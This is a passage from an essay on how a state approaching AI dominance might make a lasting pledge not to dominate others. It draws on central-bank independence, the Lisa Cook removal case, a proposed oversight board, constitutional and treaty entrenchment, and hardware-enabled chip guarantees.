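Bennett McCallum raised the most damaging objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), responding to Carl Walsh's proposal to fine the central banker for inflation. In the example above, a fine of 4 per point of inflation would exactly cancel the temptation to inflate, bring average inflation to zero and leave the banker free to respond to shocks. McCallum argued that the government would have to collect the fine, even though it wants the inflation once wages are fixed. On this view, delegation only moves the time-inconsistency problem from the interest rate to the contract, or to the power of dismissal.

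In the same model, suppose people expect Rogoff's official to deliver inflation of 1, but after they have fixed wages the government sacks her and raises inflation to 4. The loss is 8 − 4 × 3 = −4 instead of 0.5, so the government gains 4.5 by sacking her. If the scandal, the resignations and the court case would cause it a loss of more than 4.5, it keeps her. If that loss would be only 2, it will tolerate an official who delivers 2 but not anyone stricter. People then expect 2 and society loses 2, which is far better than 8. McCallum is right that delegation moves the problem, but moving it helps if sacking an official does the government more harm than breaking a promise. In a 1997 paper on the credibility of delegation, Henrik Jensen likewise found that delegation solves only part of the problem when a government can undo it at some loss to itself.

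The other reply is that the government has to sack the official publicly before it can raise inflation. If unions can renegotiate wages in time, they will expect inflation of 4, and the government's loss will be 8 instead of 0.5, on top of the scandal.

Turkey's experience is a test of both replies. Between July 2019 and March 2021, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors, the third two days after that governor had raised interest rates. When the markets reopened, the lira fell by as much as 15%. Erdoğan still pursued low rates, and annual inflation reached 85% in October 2022. After his re-election in 2023, he appointed officials who raised the main interest rate from 8.5% to 50% in less than a year, and inflation eventually came down.

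Both replies are weaker for a pledge of restraint. A government gains from inflation only if it comes as a surprise, whereas a dominant state gains from dominating its rival even if the rival saw it coming. Publicity therefore protects rivals only while they can still respond. The penalty for dismissing the board also has to be much higher, because it serves as the penalty m in the signalling game. If it is even slightly too low, an aggressive leader dismisses the board and breaks the whole pledge, whereas a penalty of only 2 still held inflation to 2.

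### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Congress gave the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, several protections, which the Supreme Court described in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Its seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". The Fed sets its own budget, and representatives of privately owned regional banks help set interest rates.

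Two earlier American central banks had similar independence and lost their charters because of it. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States lapse in 1811, after twenty years. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson, who hated having a national bank he couldn't control, vetoed a bill to extend the Second Bank's charter, and Congress didn't create another central bank for almost eighty years. Each bank outlasted only three changes of president, while the Fed has so far outlasted nineteen. Across the three banks, there were two endings in 25 successions, or 8% per succession. This estimate is close to the 10% from the earlier cases of strong and weak states, and just as rough.

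On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Within half an hour Trump called on her to resign, and on 25 August he announced that he had fired her, though her term runs until 2038. No president had tried to fire a Fed governor before. Cook denies the accusation and, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026), calls it a pretext for removing her over interest rates, which Trump had tried to get lowered for much of 2025. On 9 September a federal court ordered that she stay in office during her lawsuit.

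The Supreme Court decided her case on 29 June 2026, together with *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, an agency that enforces competition and consumer law. In *Slaughter* the Court ruled six to three that the president may remove such officials without giving a reason, overruling a 1935 precedent on which the independence of many agencies rested. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

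In *Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep the Fed's protection. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both opinions, relied on history, reasoning that the first Congress had already put a national bank beyond the president's control and that the Fed follows in that tradition. Several justices found this hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule.

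Cook's victory was narrow. The Court held that Trump should have told her the charges and let her answer them, and that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold. It didn't define "cause" or decide whether the mortgage allegations would be enough, so Trump could try again, as Semafor's *supreme court punts on future fed firings* pointed out. On 7 October he named a committee of three officials from his own administration to consider removing her. The committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyer has questioned the committee's impartiality, and says in CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* that Cook has no legal obligation to attend.

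Cook has meanwhile kept voting as she sees fit. In October she was one of two officials who dissented when the Fed left interest rates unchanged, and in November she argued in a speech for further increases, according to The Korea Times' *Fed's Cook says rate hikes needed to lower high inflation* (2026). The protection has therefore worked for more than fifteen months, but one determined governor is weak evidence. The Court itself worried that governors who could lose their jobs over any past misstep would think about that when they voted, and nobody can count the votes that officials changed out of fear. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026), if Trump succeeds in removing Cook, he can be expected to try to remove others until he can name a majority.

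### A board to hold the pledge

If the United States signed the sample pledge, Congress could create a board to apply it. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would need the board's approval to use AI, or a weapon that AI had helped to develop, against another state's government, territory or public opinion. The board should decide only whether the operation would break the pledge, not whether it was wise, just as many central banks decide how to reach an inflation target but leave the target to the government. If the board didn't rule, the operation shouldn't go ahead. Otherwise, a president could disable the board by leaving seats empty.

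The state could repel an armed attack without a ruling from the body, because the sample pledge doesn't limit defence. This exception serves the same purpose as the flexibility in Rogoff's model. The body's members should dislike domination more than the average voter does, but a member who regarded every use of force as domination would be as harmful in a real emergency as a central banker who ignored unemployment.

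Staggered terms limit how many members one president can choose. At the Fed, one of the seven seats falls vacant every two years if everyone serves a full term, so a two-term president can appoint four governors, a majority. On a body of nine members serving 18 years each, the same president would also appoint four, but that would be a minority. If a favourable ruling needed six votes, it would take twelve years of appointments for one president's nominees to supply them all. Early resignations would shorten this, and two successive presidents of the same party could appoint the six between them. The law could narrow the choice further by requiring the president to pick from a list drawn up by senior judges or by both parties' leaders in Congress, though a president might challenge that in court.

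After *Slaughter*, however, a president could probably dismiss all nine members on taking office. A board that restrained the armed forces would deal more directly with the president's own powers than the Federal Trade Commission does. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents when it considers other bodies, and the early national banks are no precedent for supervising a commander-in-chief. A constitutional amendment could protect the board. Congress can already use weaker tools listed by the Congressional Research Service, including minimum attendance rules, supermajority votes and Senate approval of members.

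Those tools work much better if the board's silence counts as refusal. A president who sacked every member would then have a board that could approve nothing until the Senate confirmed six new members, provided the law also barred temporary appointees. A friendly Senate can move fast (it confirmed Barrett to the Supreme Court in 2020 within a month), but an unfriendly one can refuse for years. Rival states would therefore watch Senate elections as closely as presidential ones. However, a Senate that wanted to obstruct the president could also block operations that the pledge allows.

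Congress could also create a weaker body within the legislative branch. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Such a body could inspect AI programmes and warn Congress, but probably couldn't veto an operation.

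The board's funding would need the same care. The Fed funds itself mainly from the interest it earns, which a board of this sort wouldn't have. Congress could grant the board a permanent income, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Fed. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But early in 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had installed, told the Fed that the bureau didn't need its next payment. An independent income therefore doesn't protect a body from its own leaders. The board would also need its own engineers and computing power, or it would have to rely on the agencies' accounts of what their systems could do.

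The Bank of England Act 1998 offers a model for an override. It lets the Treasury take over decisions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the Treasury's order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. For a pledge, the legislature should vote before the government acts, since 28 days might be enough to finish a conquest. A law could require a two-thirds vote of both houses and a year's public notice. That would make the override difficult but not impossible, as Lohmann recommends. The notice would also warn rivals, who might attack while they still could, so the government would have a strong reason not to give it lightly.

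A president could also bypass the board. Since 1978 a special court of federal judges, whom the chief justice selects for terms of up to seven years, has had to approve secret surveillance inside the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without warrants from the court. Of the court's judges, only the presiding judge knew. The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times* in December 2005, more than four years after it began. The judges were protected from dismissal throughout, but this did not stop the president from bypassing them.

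Even an imperfect board could reduce the breach risk substantially. The earlier estimate of about 5% per succession was based on a 60% chance that a new leader who wanted to break the pledge could do so. If the board cut that chance to 20%, the risk would fall to 1.7% per succession and from about 40% to 16% over ten successions, below State B's 20% limit. The 20% chance is a guess, and the calculation holds only if the board itself lasts through all ten successions.

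### Proposals for AI bodies

The best-known American proposals for an AI agency would regulate companies. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should set up an agency to license the most powerful models. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent oversight body to run a licensing system. Such an agency could stop a company from building a dangerous model, but it would have no authority over a government that used an approved model to break a pledge. Under *Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss its leaders at will, since the Court counts regulating private parties as executive power.

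Some proposals go further by making the body international. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes one institution to develop the most advanced AI and a ban on such work everywhere else. No national leader could dismiss its staff, which meets part of McCallum's objection. But its member states could still withdraw, or seize whatever it had on their territory, and McCallum's question would then apply to those states.

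The United States offered something like this in June 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Through Bernard Baruch, it proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic activity, and that no great power be able to veto punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused. It also expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the authority. A rival may see such a body as a tool of the government that designed it, even if that government considers it independent.

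### Where central banks are a poor guide

Anyone can judge a central bank by the inflation figures published every month, and check those figures against the price of bread, but a board overseeing the pledge would handle mostly secret information. If the president went ahead with an operation the board had refused, its members might not find out, and if they did, telling the public might be a crime. A law could require the board to publish how many requests it received and refused, but rivals would have no way to check the numbers.

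When a government attacks its central bank, investors also punish it within hours, as they did in Turkey. They act out of self-interest, so no one has to organise them. But the people who would lose most from a broken AI pledge are foreigners who have no vote and, under AI dominance, no means of retaliating. If a president dismissed the board, investors might sell American bonds, or they might buy them if they expected the United States to win.

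Central banks can recover from their mistakes. The Korea Times quotes Cook as saying that inflation has exceeded the Fed's 2% target for more than five and a half years. The Fed can still raise interest rates to bring it down. A board that wrongly approved the conquest of a country could not reverse its decision. If it wrongly approved only one in fifty of the operations that would breach the pledge, it would be doing well by the standards of most institutions, but it would still have an 18% chance of approving at least one out of ten such requests.

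The Fed also sets interest rates itself, so an order from Trump to lower them would have no effect until its committee voted for the cut. The AI board would have only a veto over systems that other people operate, and an officer with a direct order from the president might carry it out before the board had met. Cook waited fifteen days between her dismissal and the court order that kept her in office. In that time, the worst a captured central bank could have done was set the wrong interest rate.

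## Write the pledge into a constitution, statute or treaty

The board, its members' long terms and its income would last only as long as the law that created them. A government that wants its pledge to last after it leaves office therefore has to choose a legal form for the pledge. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to repeal than an ordinary law. Entrenchment may lower the chance that a new leader can abandon the pledge, though it can't change what she wants.

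### Who can undo each form

| Form | United States | United Kingdom | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order or policy | President, the same day | Ministers, the same day | Federal government, the same day | State Council, the same day |
| Statute | Majorities of both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both without him | Majority of the Commons (the Lords can delay most bills for about a year) | Majority of the Bundestag, for some laws also the Bundesrat | Majority of the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee |
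| Treaty | In practice the president, after any notice period | Ministers, unless leaving changes rights at home | Federal government, on the usual view | Standing Committee |
| Constitutional clause | Two-thirds of both houses and 38 of the 50 states | No separate form, so an ordinary Act is enough | Two-thirds of the Bundestag and of the Bundesrat | Two-thirds of the Congress |
| Unamendable clause | Protects only the states' equal votes in the Senate | None | Only a new constitution | None |

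The order of the rows is misleading for the United States, where a treaty is harder to adopt than a statute but easier to undo. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but a president can usually withdraw from it unilaterally.

Repealing an American statute usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, the number needed to end debate on a bill, so a party with a smaller majority needs votes from the other party. But the threshold is a Senate rule, and simple majorities abolished it for most judges in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. A British government with a majority in the Commons can move much faster. In April 2025 Parliament took a single Saturday to pass a law giving ministers power over steel companies.

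Constitutions can change quickly too. In 2009 Germany wrote a strict limit on government borrowing into its constitution, the Basic Law. After the February 2025 election, the parties that wanted to borrow more for defence did not have the two-thirds majority needed for an amendment in the new Bundestag, the elected parliament. They recalled the old Bundestag, which first debated the amendment on 13 March and passed it on 18 March. The Bundesrat, where the state governments vote, approved it three days later.

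The preamble to China's constitution states that China "opposes imperialism, hegemonism and colonialism", which condemns domination in general but promises little about China's own conduct. The 1978 constitution had promised that China would never seek hegemony or try to become a superpower. The National People's Congress left that promise out when it replaced the constitution in 1982, although Chinese leaders still make it in speeches. The 1982 constitution also limited presidents to two consecutive terms, and Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao each left the presidency after two. On 25 February 2018, near the end of Xi Jinping's first term, the Communist Party's leaders published a proposal to delete the limit. The Congress adopted it on 11 March by 2,958 votes to 2.

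Of the unamendable clauses in the table, only Germany's protects broad principles. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, the "eternity clause", forbids amendments that would affect human dignity, democracy or the federal system. Article 26, which bans preparing a war of aggression, is the closest thing in the four constitutions to a pledge of restraint. But the eternity clause doesn't list it, so a two-thirds vote could probably repeal it.

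In March 1861 the US Congress tried to reassure the slave states by proposing the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later constitutional amendment from letting Congress interfere with slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection. Seven slave states had already seceded, partly because they expected the growing free states to control the federal government for good, and the offer brought none of them back. A few states ratified the amendment before the Civil War made it moot, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. It is good that this promise failed, but its failure suggests that even the strongest legal form available may not reassure a rival.

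### Can a legislature bind the next one?

The orthodox British view is that Parliament can pass any law except one that binds a later Parliament. In *Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934), a property company relied on a 1919 Act that set rules for compensation and stated that inconsistent provisions elsewhere would have no effect. The Court of Appeal instead applied a less generous 1925 Act, because the Parliament of 1919 had no power to control what later Parliaments enacted.

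A more recent case is the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which required two-thirds of all MPs to agree to an early election. On 28 October 2019 Boris Johnson's government asked for one and got 299 votes, short of the 434 it needed. The next day it introduced a one-off bill to hold an election regardless of the 2011 Act. The bill needed only a simple majority and passed with 438 votes, and the country voted on 12 December.

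Posner and Vermeule (2002) argue in *Legislative Entrenchment* that American legislatures should be free to bind their successors. They first address the objection that this is logically impossible. If Congress passed a pledge with a rule that only a two-thirds majority could repeal it, the next Congress could repeal the rule by a simple majority and then repeal the pledge. The rule must therefore protect itself as well as the pledge. New South Wales, an Australian state, passed such a rule in 1929, requiring a referendum both to abolish the upper house of its parliament and to repeal the requirement. A new government tried to do both without a referendum, and the courts stopped it. But the courts relied on a British statute that stood above the state's parliament, and no higher law binds the British Parliament.

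Posner and Vermeule think entrenchment would be useful. Lenders might charge a government less interest if only a two-thirds vote could cancel the debt. In one of their examples, a Congress that wants to convince foreign adversaries of its resolve could station troops abroad, knowing that a later government would find it politically costly to bring them home. Or it could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote could cut. Later majorities might resent either measure but prefer the budget.

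The Supreme Court treats the rule against binding successors as settled, and several law professors have defended it, including Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. The main objection to entrenchment is that constitutional amendment already provides a way to bind later majorities. If 51 senators could require 67 to undo their work, a narrow majority could get much of the effect of an amendment without the support an amendment needs, and each party would entrench whatever it could before it lost an election. Posner and Vermeule reply that Congress already constrains its successors when it creates agencies or signs contracts. Passing a pledge with two-thirds of both houses could meet part of the objection, but an American court would probably still let a later simple majority repeal it.

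In 2010 Congress created a board and tried to make it hard for later Congresses to abolish. The board was to recommend cuts in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, if spending grew too fast, and the cuts would take effect unless Congress found equivalent savings. The law allowed Congress to abolish the board only through a special resolution, which members had to introduce by 1 February 2017 and pass by 15 August 2017 with three-fifths of each house. Members introduced resolutions in time, but Congress passed none by the deadline. In February 2018 it abolished the board anyway, in an ordinary budget law that won 240 votes in the House, 21 short of three-fifths. No president had ever appointed a member, so the board had few people to defend it.

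Britain stopped meeting its statutory foreign aid target without repealing it. A 2015 Act required ministers to spend 0.7% of national income on aid every year. If they missed the target, they had to explain why in a written statement to Parliament, and the Act ruled out any other consequence. This penalty makes m close to zero in the signalling game. In 2021 Boris Johnson's government cut aid to 0.5%, blaming the pandemic, although the Conservatives had promised in their 2019 manifesto to keep the target. The Commons backed the government by 333 votes to 298. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence.

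### Binding oneself and binding others

Writers on constitutions often compare them to the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The philosopher Jon Elster made the comparison famous in 1979, but by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he had come to think that constitutions mostly bind other people, as when a majority writes rules for minorities or for later governments and generations. He quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster also doubts that constitution-makers are as calm as Ulysses, because countries tend to write constitutions during upheavals, when passions run high.

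Both descriptions fit a pledge of restraint. A leader who fears what she herself will want once her state is dominant is binding herself, as Ulysses did, but one who fears her opponents is binding other people, and they will know it. In 1801 the American Federalists, who had just lost the presidency and Congress, created new courts and filled them with their own judges. Thomas Jefferson's Republicans repealed the law the following year. A pledge that a party passes on its way out of office risks being repealed too, even if the party is sincere. It would be safer to pass the pledge with the opposition's votes while neither party knows which will govern when the state becomes dominant.

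It is still unclear why anyone with power obeys the law. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would accept constitutional limits on a war that he and most of the country think necessary. Saying that the courts would stop him doesn't explain why he would obey judges, who have no army. Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign who can repeal the laws isn't bound by them.

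Levinson collects several reasons why institutions survive. Election losers accept the result because the alternative might be civil war. Parties that expect to take turns in office protect independent courts because each will need them in opposition. Lobbyists who have spent years learning how one system works don't want to start again in another. Some arrangements also create their own defenders. For example, tax relief on mortgages produced a large group of homeowners who would fight to keep it.

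These reasons apply to particular policies too, but Levinson suspects that they protect decision-making institutions better. People can't be sure which decisions an institution will produce over the years, so they may put up with one that sometimes rules against them. Everyone can see the drawbacks of a single policy. This makes a pledge of restraint harder to protect, because on the day the state becomes dominant, everyone will know exactly what the pledge rules out. Levinson's reasons also work mainly through citizens, but the people the pledge protects are foreigners.

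A place in the constitution might still help. Some citizens who care nothing for a hostile neighbour might object to a president who openly ignored a constitutional clause, because he might ignore the ones on elections or property next. But they would have to agree that he was ignoring it, and the government would deny it. Chafetz, in a response to Levinson, argues that people obey constitutions partly because they feel a moral obligation to be ruled by their community's decisions. If so, an official might keep the pledge because it is the law, whatever she thinks of the neighbour.

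### How long constitutions last

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) found that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. If the risk of replacement were constant, it would be about 3.6% a year. For a pledge that depended on such a constitution, the cumulative risk would pass State B's 20% limit in a little over six years, and the pledge would have about a 16% chance of lasting fifty years.

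The average is a poor guide to any one country. Brian Christopher Jones calculates that constitutions in Oceania have lasted 52 years on average, and the American one has been in force since 1789. China replaced its constitution three times between 1954 and 1982. The risk to a constitution also varies from year to year. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier paper by the same three political scientists, identified ambitious executives as a principal threat and found that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions. The approach of AI dominance could easily bring both an ambitious executive and a crisis.

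Elkins and his co-authors also found that constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, presumably because governments that can adjust a constitution have less reason to replace it. Making a pledge as rigid as possible may therefore not protect it, because a government that can't amend a clause it hates may replace the whole constitution.

### Leaving a treaty

A treaty, unlike a domestic law, gives rivals a legal right of their own. American presidents can also make binding international agreements, called executive agreements, without the Senate's two-thirds vote, either with simple majorities in both houses or, on some subjects, alone. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko followed 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which 5% were treaties. He estimates that a typical agreement has a 15% chance of ending within that period if it is a treaty and a 50% chance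 if it is an executive agreement. Spread evenly over four-year presidential terms, that is about 2% per term for treaties and 9% for executive agreements. State B could accept a risk of at most 2.2% per succession over ten successions, so a treaty would just meet that limit.

Nyarko argues that a president who makes the effort to win 67 senators' votes shows that he is serious. The gap was somewhat wider when presidents had less support in the Senate, and so had to work harder for a treaty, but he calls this evidence preliminary.

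Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko ignores how long each agreement was supposed to last. For example, the United States made many executive agreements to ship surplus crops abroad, each meant to last a few years. Nyarko counts their expiry as a failure, even though the two countries often signed another. Koremenos also points out that a treaty may last because it demands little, citing the American commitment to the convention against racial discrimination. Her criticism seems right to me, at least for a pledge. A pledge of restraint would demand almost nothing until the state became dominant, so decades in force would prove very little.

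She adds that an agreement with a fixed term can be more credible when the future is uncertain, because states will keep terms they know they can renegotiate. A pledge could, for example, let its rules for inspections and reports expire every ten years while its ban on domination continued. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends something similar for an international project to build human-level AI, with temporary rules for running the project and credible reassurances to outsiders that nobody will violate their sovereignty later.

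The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the general rules for leaving treaties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. A state may leave on the terms in the treaty or with every party's consent. If the treaty has no exit terms, a state may leave without that consent only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. The sample pledge has no end date, but it doesn't mention withdrawal either, so a later government could argue that a right to leave was implied.

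The same government might argue that dominance had fundamentally changed its circumstances. Article 62 lets a state end a treaty on that ground only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. The International Court of Justice has applied the rule strictly. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a 1977 treaty on Danube dams, even though communism had collapsed in the meantime. The designer can make the argument harder still by writing into the treaty that the parties foresee dominance.

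The US Constitution has a procedure for making treaties but none for leaving them. In 1979 President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress without deciding whether he had the power to do so. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice it required. In his first term, Trump withdrew from two more arms control treaties, as well as from the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement.

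Congress could try to forbid such exits. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, who think that presidents may withdraw when Congress is silent but that their authority would be "much less certain" if Congress barred withdrawal. They also think courts would then be more likely to hear the case. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or a new law. But Trump's administration had ignored an earlier restriction, which required the executive to wait 120 days before giving notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, an agreement that let countries fly over each other's territory. The administration gave notice in 2020 without waiting, and its lawyers declared the requirement unconstitutional.

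### A draft clause, and three ways to defeat it

A constitutional version of the sample pledge might run like this:

> 1. No one acting for the state may use artificial intelligence, or anything developed with its help, to overthrow another state's government, take its territory, or force or trick its people into adopting laws, institutions or beliefs.
> 2. The state may use the force needed to stop an armed attack that has begun, but not to replace the attacker's government.
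> 3. This article is meant to bind the state even if it becomes too strong for others to resist.
> 4. No war, emergency or necessity suspends this article.
> 5. No official may rely on an interpretation of this article that the government has not published.
> 6. Officials must refuse an order that breaches this article and report it to the board within a day. No secrecy law applies to the report.
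> 7. The legislature may amend this article, including this paragraph, only by a two-thirds vote of each house both before and after a general election.

Paragraph 7 protects itself, as Posner and Vermeule recommend. The election gives rivals months or years of warning. Paragraph 2 would be the hardest to pass. A similar rule on ordinary weapons would have stopped the Allies from replacing Germany's government in 1945.

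A government could keep the clause but escape it by reinterpreting it. Posner and Vermeule imagine a law against bicycles in a park, which a later legislature evades by declaring that two-wheelers made after 1900 are "shmicycles". A government could likewise call its systems "decision-support software", or say that it wasn't overthrowing anyone because an exiled opposition leader had invited it in. Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war, and for decades Japanese governments took this to forbid fighting in defence of an ally. In 2014 Shinzo Abe's cabinet decided that limited defence of allies was allowed, and parliament passed laws to match the following year. Japan has not amended its constitution since it took effect in 1947. A ban's wording can also leave a gap. In 2006 Germany's federal prosecutor, responding to complaints about German help for the American war in Iraq, said that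 the criminal code punished preparing a war of aggression but not waging one. Parliament has since changed the law.

Emergency powers give a government a second way to escape the pledge, even with paragraph 4 in place. Levinson quotes a 1788 letter in which James Madison predicted that, if a rebellion alarmed the public enough for the government to suspend the right to challenge detention in court, "no written prohibitions on earth would prevent the measure". In 1861 Lincoln suspended that right without asking Congress and ignored the chief justice's ruling that he couldn't. A government could also invoke paragraph 2 by claiming that an attack had begun. That claim would be hard to check for a cyber-attack, because intruders often enter a network months before they do any damage.

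American law on torture failed in both ways, and in secret. In 1994 the United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exception for war or emergency. Congress had also made torture abroad a crime. In August 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death, and that the president's powers as commander-in-chief might override the statute anyway. The CIA waterboarded three prisoners. The advice leaked in June 2004, and the department then withdrew it. The government later declined to prosecute interrogators who had stayed within the legal advice they received. The United States never left the convention, so a study like Nyarko's would count it as a treaty that survived.

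Paragraph 5 addresses that case because lawyers would have to defend their reading in public before anyone could act on it. It does nothing about a government that doesn't seek legal advice. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and helped to sponsor it, then secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, but Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, about fifteen years into it. Paragraph 6 relies on officials who understand what they are taking part in and will report it. If an AI system could run a campaign to swing a foreign election with a staff of ten, very few people would be in a position to report it.

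## Leave successors fewer means of breaking the pledge

A constitutional clause protects a pledge only if officials obey it. Before leaving office, a government can also change what its successors are able to do, or what they would lose by doing it. Economists have studied this most closely in the case of public debt, since a government that borrows leaves its successors to repay the debt whether or not they share its aims.

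### Debts the next government has to pay

Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson's *Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (1989) concerns a government that wants little public spending and knows that a bigger spender will replace it. It can't set its successor's budget, but it can cut taxes now, borrow to fill the gap and leave its successor to pay the interest. Suppose the conservatives would spend 40 a year, their successors would spend 60 without the debt, and the interest comes to 20 a year. The successors could collect 80 in taxes and still spend 60. But they dislike high taxes too, so they might collect 70 and spend 50.

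In the model, spending always falls between the levels that the two governments would choose if each governed throughout. The conservatives suffer too, because they have ensured higher taxes later. When they are more "stubborn" than their successors, they borrow more than they would if they expected to stay in office. Being stubborn here means, roughly, caring more about the level of spending than about the harm taxes do.

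Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini (1990) studied parties that disagree about what the government should buy. Suppose one party wants tanks and the other wants pensions. If the tank party borrows 10 and is certain to stay in office, it will have 10 less for tanks later. If it has only an even chance of staying, half the time the repayment will come out of pensions instead, so it expects to lose only 5 of tank spending. Both parties therefore borrow more than a government sure of reappointment would.

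Pettersson, an economist in Stockholm, tested the two theories on Swedish local governments. Alesina and Tabellini's theory predicts that any government that fears defeat will borrow more. Persson and Svensson's predicts that a left-wing government that fears defeat will borrow less, so that its opponents inherit money they'll be tempted to spend. Pettersson found that right-wing councils borrowed more when they expected to lose and left-wing councils borrowed less, as Persson and Svensson's theory predicts.

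Debt can constrain a successor without changing her mind, as a pledge must when a new government has different preferences. But it constrains her only because she wants to be able to borrow again and so would rather repay than default. A dominant state might never need a foreign lender, in which case debt would not constrain its leaders in this way.

### Why elites gave away votes

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. In their explanation, the poor could threaten revolution only occasionally, when a slump or news of an uprising abroad brought crowds onto the streets. The rich were willing to share their wealth in such a year, but the poor knew the sharing would stop once the crowds went home.

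Suppose a revolution would be worth 3 a year to the poor, and the rich can hand over at most 8 in one year. If the poor can threaten the rich only one year in four, they will receive at most 2 a year on average, so they are better off revolting while they can. If the rich extend the vote instead, the poor help set taxes even in years when they can't threaten the rich. If the new voters choose to transfer 4 a year, the poor would gain nothing from a revolution.

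If the poor could threaten the rich in three years out of four, they would receive 6 a year on average and wouldn't need the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, where workers were well organised all the time, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. Historians also give other reasons for extending the vote. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, for example, hoped to outmanoeuvre the Liberals when they passed the 1867 reform, which roughly doubled the British electorate.

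State B is in a weaker position than the poor in this model, because it can threaten A only until A becomes dominant. After that, no crisis will force A to make concessions again. A must therefore hand over whatever it concedes before it becomes dominant, in a form that a later government can't easily take back.

### What a state could hand over now

| | What A does before it is dominant | How a successor could undo it |
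|---|---|---|
| Promise to share | Nothing yet | Do nothing |
| Capability | Gives B copies of AI models and chips to run them | Build better ones |
| Ownership | Gives B shares in A's AI companies | Confiscate them |
| Veto | Gives B a key without which A's largest systems won't run | Build systems that need no key |

Capability is the hardest of these to take back. A cannot recall a model once B has a copy, just as the United States could not have undone Philippine independence without reconquering the country. But the copy falls behind as A's models improve, and B could use it to attack someone else. Shares in A's companies, by contrast, are safe only as long as A's courts and president respect them.

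A veto might not need B's key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that a user could bind to a set of rules for a fixed time. The user could not revoke the rules early, and outsiders would have proof that they were in force. The user would renew the commitment well before it ran out. If each commitment lasted six years and A renewed it every year, at least five years would always remain. A president who stopped renewing on her first day would still be bound for her whole four-year term, and B would have five years' warning.

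She could still build chips without the mechanism, and Patell and Guest note that the technology may take several years to develop. The harder difficulty is what the chips have already helped to invent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that, in the long run, checking that a state isn't developing weapons that would defeat its rivals' deterrents would mean monitoring its entire research system. (Developers could also train AI models to refuse to help attack other states, but nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable or how to prove them to a rival.)

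### Chips in escrow

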